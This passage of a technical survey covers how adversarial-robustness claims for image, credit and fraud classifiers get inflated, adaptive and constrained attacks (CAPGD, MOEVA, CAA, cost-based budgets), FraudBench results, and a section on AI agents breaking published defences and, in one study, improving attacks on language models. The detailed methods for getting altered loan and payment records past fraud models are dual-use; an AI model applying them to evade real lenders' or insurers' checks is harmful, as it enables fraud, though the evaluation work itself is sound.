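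When an attack has no perturbation budget, the tester needs another way to show that the correct answer has not changed. An image generator can add signs of disease, such as a collapsed lung, which a change of one brightness level cannot do. If it does, the classifier is right to change its answer, and the changed answer is not evidence of a weakness. These tests therefore depend on radiologists reading the generated images, which makes them slower and more expensive than running AutoAttack.

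### Who could alter a scan, and why

According to Eniolade, someone might alter an image so that a model accepts a fraudulent insurance claim, or so that an automated screening system fails to flag a scan. How hard this is depends mostly on who sends the file. A clinic that submits scans to an insurer with its claims gains from the payment and already controls every pixel, so it does not have to break into anything.

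Assuming an attack inside a hospital is much harder to justify. The attacker would need write access to the image archive or to the connection between the scanner and the classifier. With that access, they could replace the scan with another patient's, delete it or change the written report without knowing anything about the classifier. Clinicians also look at the images. A triage tool such as CXRDetectAI only decides which X-rays a specialist reads first, so a successful attack delays the reading but doesn't replace it. The hospital's software may also resize or compress the image before it reaches the classifier, which could remove a change of one brightness level.

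None of this rules the attack out. A radiologist who compares a swapped scan with the patient's earlier ones may notice the wrong anatomy, but a faint perturbation leaves the anatomy intact. Delay can be harmful when the finding is urgent. Detectors are not a dependable safeguard, because attackers can design changes that fool both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

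On balance, the insurance case is more convincing than the hospital one, because the person who gains also supplies the image and a doctor may never look at it. In a hospital, the CT and MRI figures are of little use for judging risk until someone has established who can write to the archive.

### Gradient masking

In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences for image classifiers that turned out to be ineffective. They name gradient masking as the most common reason for wrong claims of robustness. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients stop guiding an attack to inputs the model misclassifies, even though such inputs are about as close to the original as before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), where they showed that eight of these defences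 were ineffective.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the image reaches the classifier. The levels are 1/7, or 0.143, apart. The gradient is 0 almost everywhere, as with the rounded payment fields in the dispute over CLEVER, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

If an attacker raises every pixel by 8/255 (0.031) and brightness values are evenly spread, about 22% of the pixels (0.031/0.143) cross into the next level, and each of those jumps by the full 0.143. The average change that reaches the classifier is 0.22 × 0.143 = 0.031, the same as without the defence. The rounding therefore hides the direction of the attack but does not weaken the attack.

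The attacker can recover the direction by ignoring the rounding only when computing the gradient, much as Weng and colleagues proposed for CLEVER. If a defence adds random noise, the gradient changes from one pass to the next, so the attacker averages several passes until the noise mostly cancels out.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured what these fixes do to two defences that need little computation: JPEG compression, which also involves rounding, and added noise. The inputs were images of web-shop pages for AI agents to read, not the usual test photographs. The researchers first ran an attack that did not take the defence into account, then one designed to get through it.

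| Defence | Attacker does not know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The test used only 60 pages, so these figures are rough. The interval for compression was 28.3% to 51.7% before and 1.7% to 16.7% after, which is still a clear drop. This drop also gives less reason to expect that compression in a hospital's image system would remove an attack, at least if the attacker knows the settings.

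Some inflated scores come from simple coding errors. In the title of a 2024 paper listed in Gwern's *‘adversarial examples’ directory*, Carlini reports that fixing one line of code breaks Sabre, a defence published the same year at a major security conference.

### Attacks fitted to each defence

The rounding trick is an adaptive attack, one that a tester designs around how a particular defence works. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with such attacks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). By then researchers knew about gradient masking, and several of the developers had tried adaptive attacks on their own models, but those attacks were too weak. A developer who has spent months on a defence may not be well suited to finding its weakest point, and has little reason to keep looking after the first few attempts fail.

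Even a good-faith adaptive test can miss something. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an add-on for already trained networks that cancels small variations in their internal features around the average values, so that small changes to the input have less effect. The developers built an adaptive attack that avoided changes the add-on would cancel. It lowered robust accuracy further than a standard 50-step attack did, but most of the add-on's benefit seemed to remain.

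When Bunzel ranked models by AutoAttack alone, networks with MeanSparse came first in all four RobustBench rankings. The same networks have lower scores on the leaderboard's own list. The last column shows a network with the same architecture and nearly the same clean accuracy, but without MeanSparse.

| Test | MeanSparse under AutoAttack | MeanSparse on the leaderboard | Without MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
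| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.56% |

The list includes no explanation for the lower scores, but they probably come from an attack fitted to MeanSparse, since the leaderboard is meant to show the best known robust accuracy. If so, the add-on's gain of 1.6 to 2.6 points existed only under AutoAttack, and the networks without it are slightly more robust in every case. A drop of two or three points is small compared with the collapse of a defence that masks its gradients, but here it changed which model ranked first.

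### The AutoAttack re-evaluation

Adaptive attacks take experts time to write, so nobody can write one for every published model. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack doesn't have to be rewritten for each model. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review that comes with a testing tool, reports that AutoAttack lowered the published scores of nearly all the models Croce and Hein re-tested, often by more than 10 percentage points.

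The worst cases on RobustBench's list from late 2020 were four published defences with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% on CIFAR-10 but robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%. Peer review at leading conferences had not caught the problem in two of them.

Switching to a stronger attack lowers measured robustness less for well-tested models than for others, but it still lowers it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports scores for a group of adversarially trained ImageNet models at an L∞ budget of 4/255. For eleven of them, robust accuracy was between 2.3 and 6.0 points higher under 100 steps of projected gradient descent than under AutoAttack. One model led another by 2.4 points under projected gradient descent but trailed it by 0.7 points under AutoAttack.

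AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples even on models whose gradients appear normal. *Auto-ART* describes a problem called imbalanced gradients. Many attacks use a loss with two parts, the correct class's score and the highest competing score. If one part's gradient is much larger than the other's, the attack mostly follows that part and may miss an easier way to cause an error. An attack that treats the two parts separately beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

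### Signs that a score is inflated

Several of these warning signs are visible in a test report without any new experiment:

- The model rounds, compresses or otherwise processes its input, behaves randomly, or runs a search before answering. Such features often just make gradient attacks harder, although defences that come with a proof, such as randomised smoothing, do provide real robustness.
- An attack that sees only outputs, or adversarial examples made for another model, succeed more often than a white-box attack.
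- A single-step attack does as well as a many-step one. The extra steps should help, unless the gradients point nowhere useful.
- Some inputs survive even when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Accuracy under attack is close to clean accuracy. The leading models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lose about 20 points at the usual L∞ budgets, so a model that loses 3 needs an explanation.
- The score is far above the leaderboard for the same data, norm and budget. A claim of 85% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would beat the best known result by 11 points.
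- The developer ran only standard attacks on an unusual defence, or reports an adaptive attack without saying which part of the defence it targets.
- AutoAttack's software printed a warning. It flags some models whose robustness it may be overestimating, and RobustBench particularly asks for adaptive tests of those.

A clean report on all of these points is still weak evidence. MeanSparse would have passed most of them.

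### AI agents that test defences

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best way to break a defence until recently was for an expert to write an attack program and run it. Running the program took little effort, but writing it took a lot of the expert's time. AutoAdvExBench measures how well AI agents can do the expert's job.

Carlini and colleagues narrowed about 612,000 papers down to 211 defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run even after a few hours of work, often because it needed outdated software. That left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which are real defences rewritten in code that is easy to follow.

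For each defence, an agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images that the model misclassifies. The defence counts as broken if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy. The agent first gets the model running, then makes it possible to compute gradients, tries a single-step attack, and finally extends that attack to many steps.

The original version, from March 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. The version Carlini and colleagues presented at a conference in July 2025 added Claude Opus 4 and a combination of agents.

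| Agent | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination | 87% | 37% |

These models are more than a year old, and current ones are much more capable, so the results in the table are best read as a minimum. Model fees were already low in March 2025, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

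Many of the agents' failures had nothing to do with how robust the defences were. Sonnet 3.7 got only 31 of the 51 research defences running in a usable form. It obtained gradients for 22 of these, made the single-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. None of the agents in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version lacked. Gradient masking stopped some of the remaining attempts. In these, the agent followed the gradient but could not make the classifier give a wrong answer, and it never worked out why.

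Agents can also invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved attacks on language models by repeatedly proposing and testing new versions, and ended up with methods that beat more than 30 existing ones. The researchers want such automated research to become the minimum test for any new defence. They did not test image classifiers, but the same process would apply.

Agents are already reliable at the easier task of following a fixed test plan. Eniolade gave three models a trained clinical classifier, patient data and written instructions for an audit, but no code. The classifiers predicted breast cancer or death in intensive care from tables of patient data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, while the older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. The 18 runs cost $12 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, $8 with GPT-4.1 (about 44 cents per audit) and $27 with GPT-4o.

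Eniolade's audit plan uses a single-step attack and a simplified search for the decision boundary from 50 starting points. It then combines the results into one score with measures of privacy and of how well the model's probabilities match real outcomes. An agent can follow the plan perfectly and still overstate robustness, because the plan doesn't include a search for better attacks.

### How long a robustness figure lasts

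Some robustness figures have stayed the same for years. RobustBench's lists from late 2020 and March 2025 share 24 defended CIFAR-10 models at the L∞ budget of 8/255, and each model has the same robust accuracy on both lists, to two decimal places. This may be because nobody submitted a better attack on these models. But Scionis and colleagues' newer combinations of attacks also came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack on average in the L∞ norm, which suggests that the figures for such models are close to correct.

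Robustness figures that depend on a defence added to the model become outdated much sooner. They can remain valid until someone writes an attack for that particular defence, which may take an expert days. When an agent can try to write one for a few dollars, a validator can run this test on every new version of a model, and so can a fraudster who has a copy of it.

An agent's failure to break a model is hard to interpret, because the agent may have failed because of old code rather than the model's robustness. A bank or hospital testing its own model can rule this out by giving the agent working code with usable gradients. The task is then more like attacking the course defences, where agents broke 87%, than the research code, where they broke 37%. Even then, the result only describes what that year's agents could find, so a defence that withstood every agent in 2025 would need to be tested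 again with those of 2026.

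## How attacks are adapted to tabular records

An attack on tabular records needs rules about which changes are possible. An image attack can raise or lower any pixel value and still produce an image, but most changes to the numbers in a loan file produce a record that is inconsistent or that no applicant could submit. The choice of rules can alter the measured robustness as much as the choice of attack.

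### Why a small norm means little

A norm treats all fields alike, but the fields of a loan file differ in unit, type, how hard they are to change and who can change them. Sarkar and colleagues standardised the fields, which corrects only for the differences in unit.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a fraud detector that uses only a payment's amount and the device that sent it. A change from $200 to $201 looks small, but there is no obvious way to measure the size of a change from an Android phone to an iPhone. The fraudster also has no reason to keep the change in amount small, since a $2,000 payment that evades detection is worth ten times as much as a $200 one.

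The problem is clearest with categorical fields. Models usually store a category in one-hot form, with one column for each possible value, a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in all the others. Changing the category swaps a 1 and a 0, so the change has an L2 norm of √2 whatever the field. In a home-loan example, Kireev and colleagues put the cost of applying on a different weekday at $0.10 and the cost of a fake university diploma at $1,000, although both changes have the same norm.

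The size of a change still matters where people check files by hand, because they may question a record that looks odd. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy) keeps a distance norm in its tests partly for this reason.

### Four kinds of constraint

A feasible record is one that obeys the rules of its domain. Testers write these rules as four kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | Example | Form in the program |
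|---|---|---|
| Range | a loan amount is positive | a lowest and a highest value for each field |
| Category | a loan runs for 36 or 60 months | a one-hot block with exactly one 1 |
| Mutability | an applicant cannot edit a credit bureau entry | a mask with 1 for open fields and 0 for frozen ones |
| Relation | open accounts cannot exceed total accounts | a formula that links fields |

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) identified 94 range limits, 19 frozen fields and 10 relations, 7 of them non-linear, for LendingClub's loan data. The later work on the same data took the range limits from the lowest and highest values in the training set. This is convenient, but it rules out as impossible any applicant with a higher income than anyone in the training data.

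A search program needs to know how badly a record breaks a relation as well as whether it does. Simonetto and colleagues therefore translate each formula into a penalty that is 0 when the record obeys it:

- a = b becomes |a − b|.
- a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b).
- "Both rules hold" becomes the sum of their penalties.
- "At least one rule holds" becomes the smaller of their penalties.

Suppose an attack produces a loan with a term of 48 months, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total. The term rule gives min(|48 − 36|, |48 − 60|) = 12 and the account rule gives max(0, 12 − 10) = 2, so the penalty is 14. This sum mixes months with accounts, so a tester has to put the fields on a common scale before adding the penalties. Otherwise a rule about dollars could outweigh all the others.

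Formulas can also refer to the record's original values. For example, a bank could require that the number of past defaults not fall below its original value.

### The instalment rule

The monthly instalment on a loan follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

I = L · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

For 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, (1.01)^36 is 1.43077, so the instalment is 10,000 × 0.0143077 / 0.43077 = 332.14.

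If an attack lowers the loan amount from 10,000 to 9,000 but leaves the monthly instalment at 332.14, the record is inconsistent, and the lender's software can reject it before the model scores it. The attack must also change the instalment to 298.93. If it instead extends the original loan to 60 months, it must change the instalment to 222.44. In both cases, the L0 norm counts two changed fields, although the applicant has made only one decision.

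Errors in the checking program are easy to make and can be mistaken for robustness. If a programmer enters the yearly rate of 12% where the formula needs the monthly 1%, the program calculates an instalment of 1,220.64 and rejects every valid record. The simplest safeguard is to run the program on genuine records first, since nearly all of them should pass.

### Discarding invalid records or repairing them

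The easiest way to respect the constraints is to run an ordinary attack and discard the invalid results. But an attack that changes the amount and the instalment separately will almost never produce a pair that fits the formula. It also gives categories fractional values, such as a card that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard. Nearly all the results are then discarded, and the model looks robust only because so few valid records were left to test it.

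Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, compare this with repairing the record during the attack. Each step of their repaired version works as follows:

1. The attack calculates a change to every field.
2. The mask multiplies the change by 0 in each frozen field.
3. The program trims the total change to the budget.
4. The program repairs the record. It recomputes the instalment, or sets the largest column in each one-hot block to 1 and the rest to 0.

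On loan data, discarding invalid attacks left about 4 successful valid ones per run, while repairing them with a mask produced more than 2,800 on the same model with the same budget.

Repairing the record only once, at the end of the attack, also works badly. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran projected gradient descent and then used a mathematical solver to look for a valid record near each result. Either the classifier classified the repaired record correctly, or the solver found no valid record within the budget. Repairing after every step works better because the next gradient is computed at a record that is valid or close to valid.

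A lender calculates the instalment, so the applicant cannot enter a lower one, but the instalment must still change with the loan amount. Applying the mask before the repair makes it possible to block direct changes to the instalment while letting the repair update it.

A mask can also increase the number of valid attacks. In the loan test without a mask, the program repaired the instalment but not relations between other fields, such as open and total accounts, and about a fifth of the altered records stayed invalid. With the mask, all of them were valid, probably because the attack could no longer change the fields that broke those relations. In online payments, the mask reduced the number of valid attacks because it froze many of the fields that the model relied on.

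Repairing categories can prevent an attack from changing them. Zeng and colleagues use an L∞ budget of 0.1. If that budget also applies to the one-hot columns, as their description implies, the column that held the 1 can fall only to 0.9 and the others can rise only to 0.1. The repair then always restores the original category, so the test never tries a different card type, although a fraudster could easily switch. The same happens with any L∞ budget below 0.5.

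### CAPGD, MOEVA and CAA

C-PGD, an early gradient attack for constrained records, subtracts the constraint penalties from the loss that projected gradient descent tries to increase, so each step aims to move the record towards being both misclassified and valid. It seldom succeeded, and Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy suspected this was because its step sizes followed a fixed schedule, it did not check validity along the way, and it started only from the original record.

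Their replacement, CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive PGD), halves the step size when progress stalls, as Auto-PGD does. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which helps the search continue past small dips in the loss. After each move, the program recalculates every field that must equal a formula, such as the instalment. The attack runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, and the tester chooses only the number of steps.

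CAPGD works poorly when there are many relations, because each penalty adds its own gradient and, with hundreds of them, the gradients conflict. On a network-traffic dataset with 360 relations, it broke none of the five models.

MOEVA (Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack), which Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues introduced alongside C-PGD, uses no gradients. It starts with many copies of the original record, because the original already obeys all the rules. It then repeats three operations:

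1. Crossover builds new records from pairs of existing ones, taking a stretch of fields from one and the rest from the other.
2. Mutation makes random changes to the mutable fields, within their ranges.
3. Selection compares the records on three measures: the model's score for the original class, the distance from the original record and the constraint penalty. Lower is better on each.

Selection favours candidate records unless another candidate is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. Suppose one candidate has a score of 0.4, a distance of 0.2 and no penalty. A candidate with a score of 0.5, a distance of 0.3 and no penalty ranks lower, because it is worse on two measures and equal on the third. A candidate with a score of 0.3, a distance of 0.4 and a penalty of 5 can stay, because its score is lower and a later mutation might make it valid.

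In the standard setting, MOEVA creates 100 new records in each of 100 generations, or about 10,000 predictions for each record under attack.

CAA (Constrained Adaptive Attack) combines the two methods by running CAPGD on every record and then MOEVA on those that CAPGD failed to break. An attack succeeds only if the final record satisfies every rule, stays within the budget and is misclassified. Because CAPGD handles the easy records quickly, CAA ran up to five times faster than MOEVA alone. Simonetto and colleagues recommend it as the minimum test for tabular neural networks.

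A longer search doesn't always give a better result. On one loan model, MOEVA's success rate peaked at 100 generations and was lower after 1,000, probably because selection has to discard some candidates even when none is better than the others on every measure, and it sometimes discarded a successful one. A tester can avoid this by saving every successful record as soon as it appears.

Larger budgets can cause a similar failure. The same model's robust accuracy under CAA was 2.2% at a budget of 1 and 7.1% at a budget of 5. True robust accuracy never rises with the budget, so if the measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed adversarial examples, and the tester should use the lower value for the larger budget too.

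### Tree models

Decision trees have no usable gradient, so gradient attacks fail on them. Some software then returns the record unchanged, and the test would show no loss of accuracy. Zeng and colleagues label such results for XGBoost as a clean reference, not as evidence of robustness, and rely on Square Attack instead. MOEVA also works on trees because it needs only the model's scores.

If the model returns only a decision, the tester can search for the decision boundary as HopSkipJump does, but has to keep the categories valid. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on boosted trees, random forests and other models. The attack makes increasingly large random changes until the decision flips, then locates the boundary by binary search. It then moves one field at a time back towards its original value, using the nearest valid category where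 necessary, and keeps each move only if the decision stays flipped.

The attack chooses which fields to change using SHAP values, which estimate how much each field contributed to a prediction. Kazoom and colleagues describe the method as needing only the model's decisions and report between 3 and 8 iterations per record. But estimating SHAP values requires access to the model, many more queries or a substitute model, so the iteration count probably understates the attacker's work. Kazoom and colleagues also weight distance by SHAP value, so a change to an influential field counts as large even if it takes the attacker no effort.

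### Changes that spread into other fields

Before a fraud model scores a payment, the bank usually calculates aggregates from the card's history, such as the total spent in the last hour. The fraudster can change the payment directly but can change the aggregates only through it.

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, worked on this problem at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, with about 250 calculated fields. If a card's total for the last hour is 1,200, including the current payment of 100, lowering that payment to 50 makes the total 1,150. An attack that edits the total directly could set it to any number, including one that no payment would produce.

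Counts are harder to change. To raise the number of payments in the last 24 hours from 5 to 12, a fraudster would have to move or add seven other payments, and each of these would alter other aggregates. Melo and colleagues therefore change only the raw payment and recalculate the fields that depend on it.

The researchers update sums exactly. Changing a payment's time is harder, because different payments then fall inside each window, and exact recalculation is slow. For busy groups, such as all of a large shop's sales in a month, they look up the average value at the new time. For a single card, they train a model to estimate the new value. They drop the aggregates that these models estimate poorly, after checking that the fraud model does not get noticeably worse without them. A validator would need to ask whether the bank's live model uses the dropped aggregates, because the test does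 not cover them.

Melo and colleagues measure the size of an attack on the raw payment, scoring each change from 0 to 100 based on interviews with fraud experts. Disguising the network scores 3, a false location 4, a different time up to 18, a different amount up to 26 and a completely new card 49. These scores reflect effort better than a norm does, but they have no meaning outside the test.

### Budgets in money

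Kireev and colleagues measure cost in dollars. Each change to a field has a price, and the cost of an attack is the sum of the prices. The budget ε becomes the most that the attacker will spend. For home loans, they assumed these prices:

| Change to the application | Price |
|---|---|
| Another weekday or hour | $0.10 |
| A phone number | $10 |
| Temporary ownership of a car | $100 |
| Education or family status | $1,000 |
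| Income | $1 for each extra $1 |
| External credit score, halfway to the maximum | $10,000 |

The last price is based on "piggybacking", in which someone with an excellent credit record shares an account with a buyer for a fee. Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal moves the buyer's score halfway to the maximum of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large when measured by a norm.

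Under a fixed budget, all attacks still count as equally valuable. Kireev and colleagues therefore also define an attack's utility as its gain minus its cost. In their payment data, the gain is the amount of the payment, and changing the device type costs $0.10, the email domain $0.20 and the card type $20. Changing all three costs $20.30, which would lose the fraudster $5.30 on a $15 payment but leave a profit of $179.70 on a $200 one. A fraudster who wants a profit of at least $50 from each attack will spend at most the payment amount minus $50.

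Kireev and colleagues find such attacks with a greedy search that works on any model that returns scores, including trees. At each step, the search tries every single-field change and picks the one that most raises the score for the attacker's desired answer per dollar spent. Suppose a new email domain costs $0.20 and raises the score by 0.05, while a new card costs $20 and raises it by 0.6. The email gives 0.25 per dollar and the card 0.03, so the search changes the email first. If the attacker then needs the card too, and the card alone would have been enough, the $0.20 was wasted. At least half of the attacks found this way cost the minimum possible, but a few cost over 100 times as much.

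A validator can directly interpret the share of frauds that get through for $20 or less, or the share on which a fraudster makes a profit. Kireev and colleagues calculate average cost and average profit only over successful attacks, so these averages, like ART's "empirical robustness", mean little without a success rate.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to set the prices. Kireev and colleagues took some from online criminal markets and made up others for illustration. They point out that the defender needs only a lower limit on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands an attack at one price also withstands it at a higher price. By the same logic, the defender should estimate the attacker's gains on the high side.

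The price of falsifying income depends heavily on the lender's checks. An applicant can add $20,000 for free if nobody verifies income, but has to pay for a convincing forgery if the lender asks for payslips.

The gain depends on whether the applicant intends to repay. Kireev and colleagues set it equal to the full loan, which fits someone who will never repay. A borrower who intends to repay and only wants a better rate gains far less. On the 10,000 loan over 36 months, cutting the monthly rate from 1% to 0.75% lowers the instalment from 332.14 to 318.00 and saves about 509 in total.

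Kireev and colleagues avoid fields that depend on one another, so their search has no instalment rule. CAA handles such rules but measures changes with a norm, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their budget does not represent money either. In principle, a tester could combine such rules with monetary costs. MOEVA can minimise any number, so the tester could replace its distance with a cost calculated from a price list.

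### When the new answer is right

All these methods rely on an assumption from image research that an attack does not change the correct answer. This assumption can fail in credit, where an applicant whose income has really risen may deserve a different answer.

The assumption that an altered record keeps its correct label mostly holds for fraud, because a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whichever phone the thief uses. It can fail badly elsewhere. Two of the datasets on which Kazoom and colleagues report high success rates describe tic-tac-toe boards and a set of scales. In both, the fields themselves determine the correct label, which depends on who has three in a row or which side is heavier. Changing a square can change who has won, so a model that then changes its answer may be correct.

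Kireev and colleagues deliberately do not require the true class to stay the same. They treat any feasible change as a threat if it achieves the attacker's goal within budget. This definition is reasonable for fraud, but in lending it can count a good decision as a failure.

Research on strategic classification, the study of how people adapt to decision rules, can help separate gaming from improvement. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) call a response gaming if it changes the prediction but not the real outcome, and improvement if it changes both. They measure the improvement a classifier causes as the average outcome after people respond to it minus the average before. If repayment rises from 80% to 83% of borrowers, the improvement is 3 percentage points. Some borrowers may still be gaming the model, since the measure is an average.

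Changes to a loan file can game the classifier or improve the actual outcome, but earlier models allowed for only one of these. According to *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023), the standard gaming model assumes that changing the fields never affects the outcome, while the standard improvement model makes gaming impossible.

Miller and colleagues show that checking whether each field causes repayment can mislead. If a model uses only the applicant's savings balance, an applicant can raise it by borrowing money from a friend for a day, which doesn't improve the ability to repay, or by spending less every month, which does. Although the balance is only a symptom of careful spending, the model still encourages real improvement if spending less is the easier way to raise it.

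Miller and colleagues prove that designing classifiers that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) develops an approach that might let a lender learn some of these causal relationships by watching how applicants respond. If people who raise their balance after a rule change repay no more often than before, the balance probably was not a cause of repayment.

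The same distinction matters for algorithmic recourse, the practice of telling rejected applicants what they could change to be accepted. A search for the easiest change that wins approval can serve as an attack or as advice. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, argue that recommending a change that wins acceptance without real improvement is recommending "fooling the predictor". They would recommend only changes that improve the outcome, and design the model to stay accurate after people follow the advice. Their guarantees require correct causal knowledge. Advice that leads to gaming also harms the lender. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) notes that gaming makes a deployed model less accurate, so the lender has to redesign it, and the old advice often stops working.

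For a robustness test, the question is whether the true answer changed along with the file:

| Change to the loan file | Is repayment more likely? | If the model now approves |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant applies on a Tuesday instead of a Sunday | no | an error |
| A relative's car is in the applicant's name for a month | no | an error |
| The applicant claims $5,000 more income than they earn | no | an error |
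| The applicant gets a $5,000 raise | probably | probably correct |
| The applicant asks for 9,000 instead of 10,000 | probably | possibly correct |

Suppose a model correctly rejects 100 applicants, and an attack wins approval for 60 of them. For 35, the attack involves a false statement or an irrelevant detail, and for the other 25 it only reduces the loan amount requested. If every approval counts as an error, robust accuracy on these applicants is 40%. If all 25 smaller loans would be repaid, those approvals are correct and robust accuracy is 65%. Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so a report should give both figures. Zeng and colleagues treat the loan amount as a field that the borrower controls, so some of their successful attacks may only request a smaller loan.

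Counting every approval as an error also favors worse models, because the surest way to pass is to remove all the fields that applicants can change. When Kireev and colleagues did this with home loans, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, close to the 50.1% expected from guessing. Such a model would also ignore a real pay raise.

A loan applicant who falsely reports an income of $5,000 produces the same file as an otherwise identical applicant who really earns it, so no classifier can treat them differently, even after adversarial training. The lender can tell them apart only through a check outside the model, such as asking the employer. When nobody verifies income, robust accuracy therefore measures how much the lender's decision depends on the applicant's word.

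## Experiments on credit and fraud models

The 2018 loan-grading experiment by Sarkar and colleagues covered one network and one lender. Later researchers built benchmarks, which put many models or many attacks through the same test.

TabularBench (2024), from the team that developed the CAA attack, was the first large benchmark of adversarial robustness for tabular data. It tests neural networks against attacks that respect domain constraints and ranks them on a public leaderboard. Zeng and colleagues point out that it was not designed mainly for fraud detection, where positive cases are rare, banks rely on decision trees and the attacker controls only some of the fields.

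TabAttackBench (2025) compares attacks rather than models, scoring each on how often it succeeds and how hard the altered record is to spot. These goals can conflict. Claiming an income of $500,000 instead of $50,000 may fool the model more often than claiming $55,000, but it is also more likely to make a loan officer suspicious.

FraudBench, the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, measures how much a robustness figure depends on the rules of the test.

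### One model under four sets of rules

The benchmark uses four public datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Records | Fraud or default |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | card payments with anonymised fields | 284,807 | 0.17% |
| IEEE-CIS | online card payments from a 2019 competition | 590,540 | 3.5% |
| LendingClub | loans, labelled by whether the borrower defaulted | 1,340,968 | 20.0% |
| Sparkov | simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% |

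To save computation, Zeng and colleagues sampled a tenth of each dataset and used a fifth of that sample for testing. The LendingClub test set therefore has about 26,800 loans, and the IEEE-CIS test set has about 11,800 payments, roughly 410 of them fraudulent. The CCFD test set has only about 10 frauds.

In the main experiment, the researchers attacked a small neural network with CAPGD, using ten steps and an L∞ budget of 0.1. They first ran the attack with no constraints, then discarded the invalid results, then repaired each record during the attack, and finally added a mask that freezes the fields an attacker cannot change. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve and the number of valid successes, which are altered records that changed the model's prediction and satisfied every constraint. All figures are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

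| Dataset | Result | No attack | Unconstrained | Filtered | Repaired | Repaired and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | valid successes | – | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| LendingClub | area | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | valid successes | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | area | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | valid successes | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
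| Sparkov | area | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

A bank that only filtered its results would have concluded that the loan model was safe.

The filtered areas are also misleading. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, filtering left no valid altered records to score, yet the area is exactly the same as with no attack. The program apparently replaced each invalid altered record with the original. If so, a filtered score is little more than the clean score.

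On Sparkov, repair alone raised the area from 0.005 to 0.440. Most of the damage from the unconstrained attack must therefore have come from impossible records, such as a purchase spread over several categories.

CCFD served as a control because its fields are mathematical mixtures of the original ones, which leaves no meaningful rules to enforce. Filtering changed nothing on it. The attack lowered the area from 0.683 to 0.598 without changing any decisions, so the area can fall even when no fraud gets through. The drop may also be due to chance, since the test set had only about 10 frauds.

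### Why the mask had opposite effects

On LendingClub, the mask stopped the attack from breaking rules but did not make it succeed less often. Without the mask, 2,071 successes obeyed the rules. These were 73.2% of all successes, so the total was about 2,830. With the mask, the total was again about 2,830, and all of them obeyed the rules.

On IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 198 successes without the mask (93.7 / 0.474) and only 4.3 with it. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the fields that each model relies on. A loan model relies heavily on fields that borrowers fill in themselves, such as income, loan amount and purpose, while the payment model relies mostly on internal fields that a fraudster cannot edit.

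This explanation is plausible, but the LendingClub result cannot show whether the mask hindered the attacker. With a fifth of the loans in default, random scores would give an area of 0.20. The lowest possible area is about 0.11, when every good loan is scored as riskier than every bad one. The attack reached that minimum with and without the mask. A smaller attack budget might have revealed a difference.

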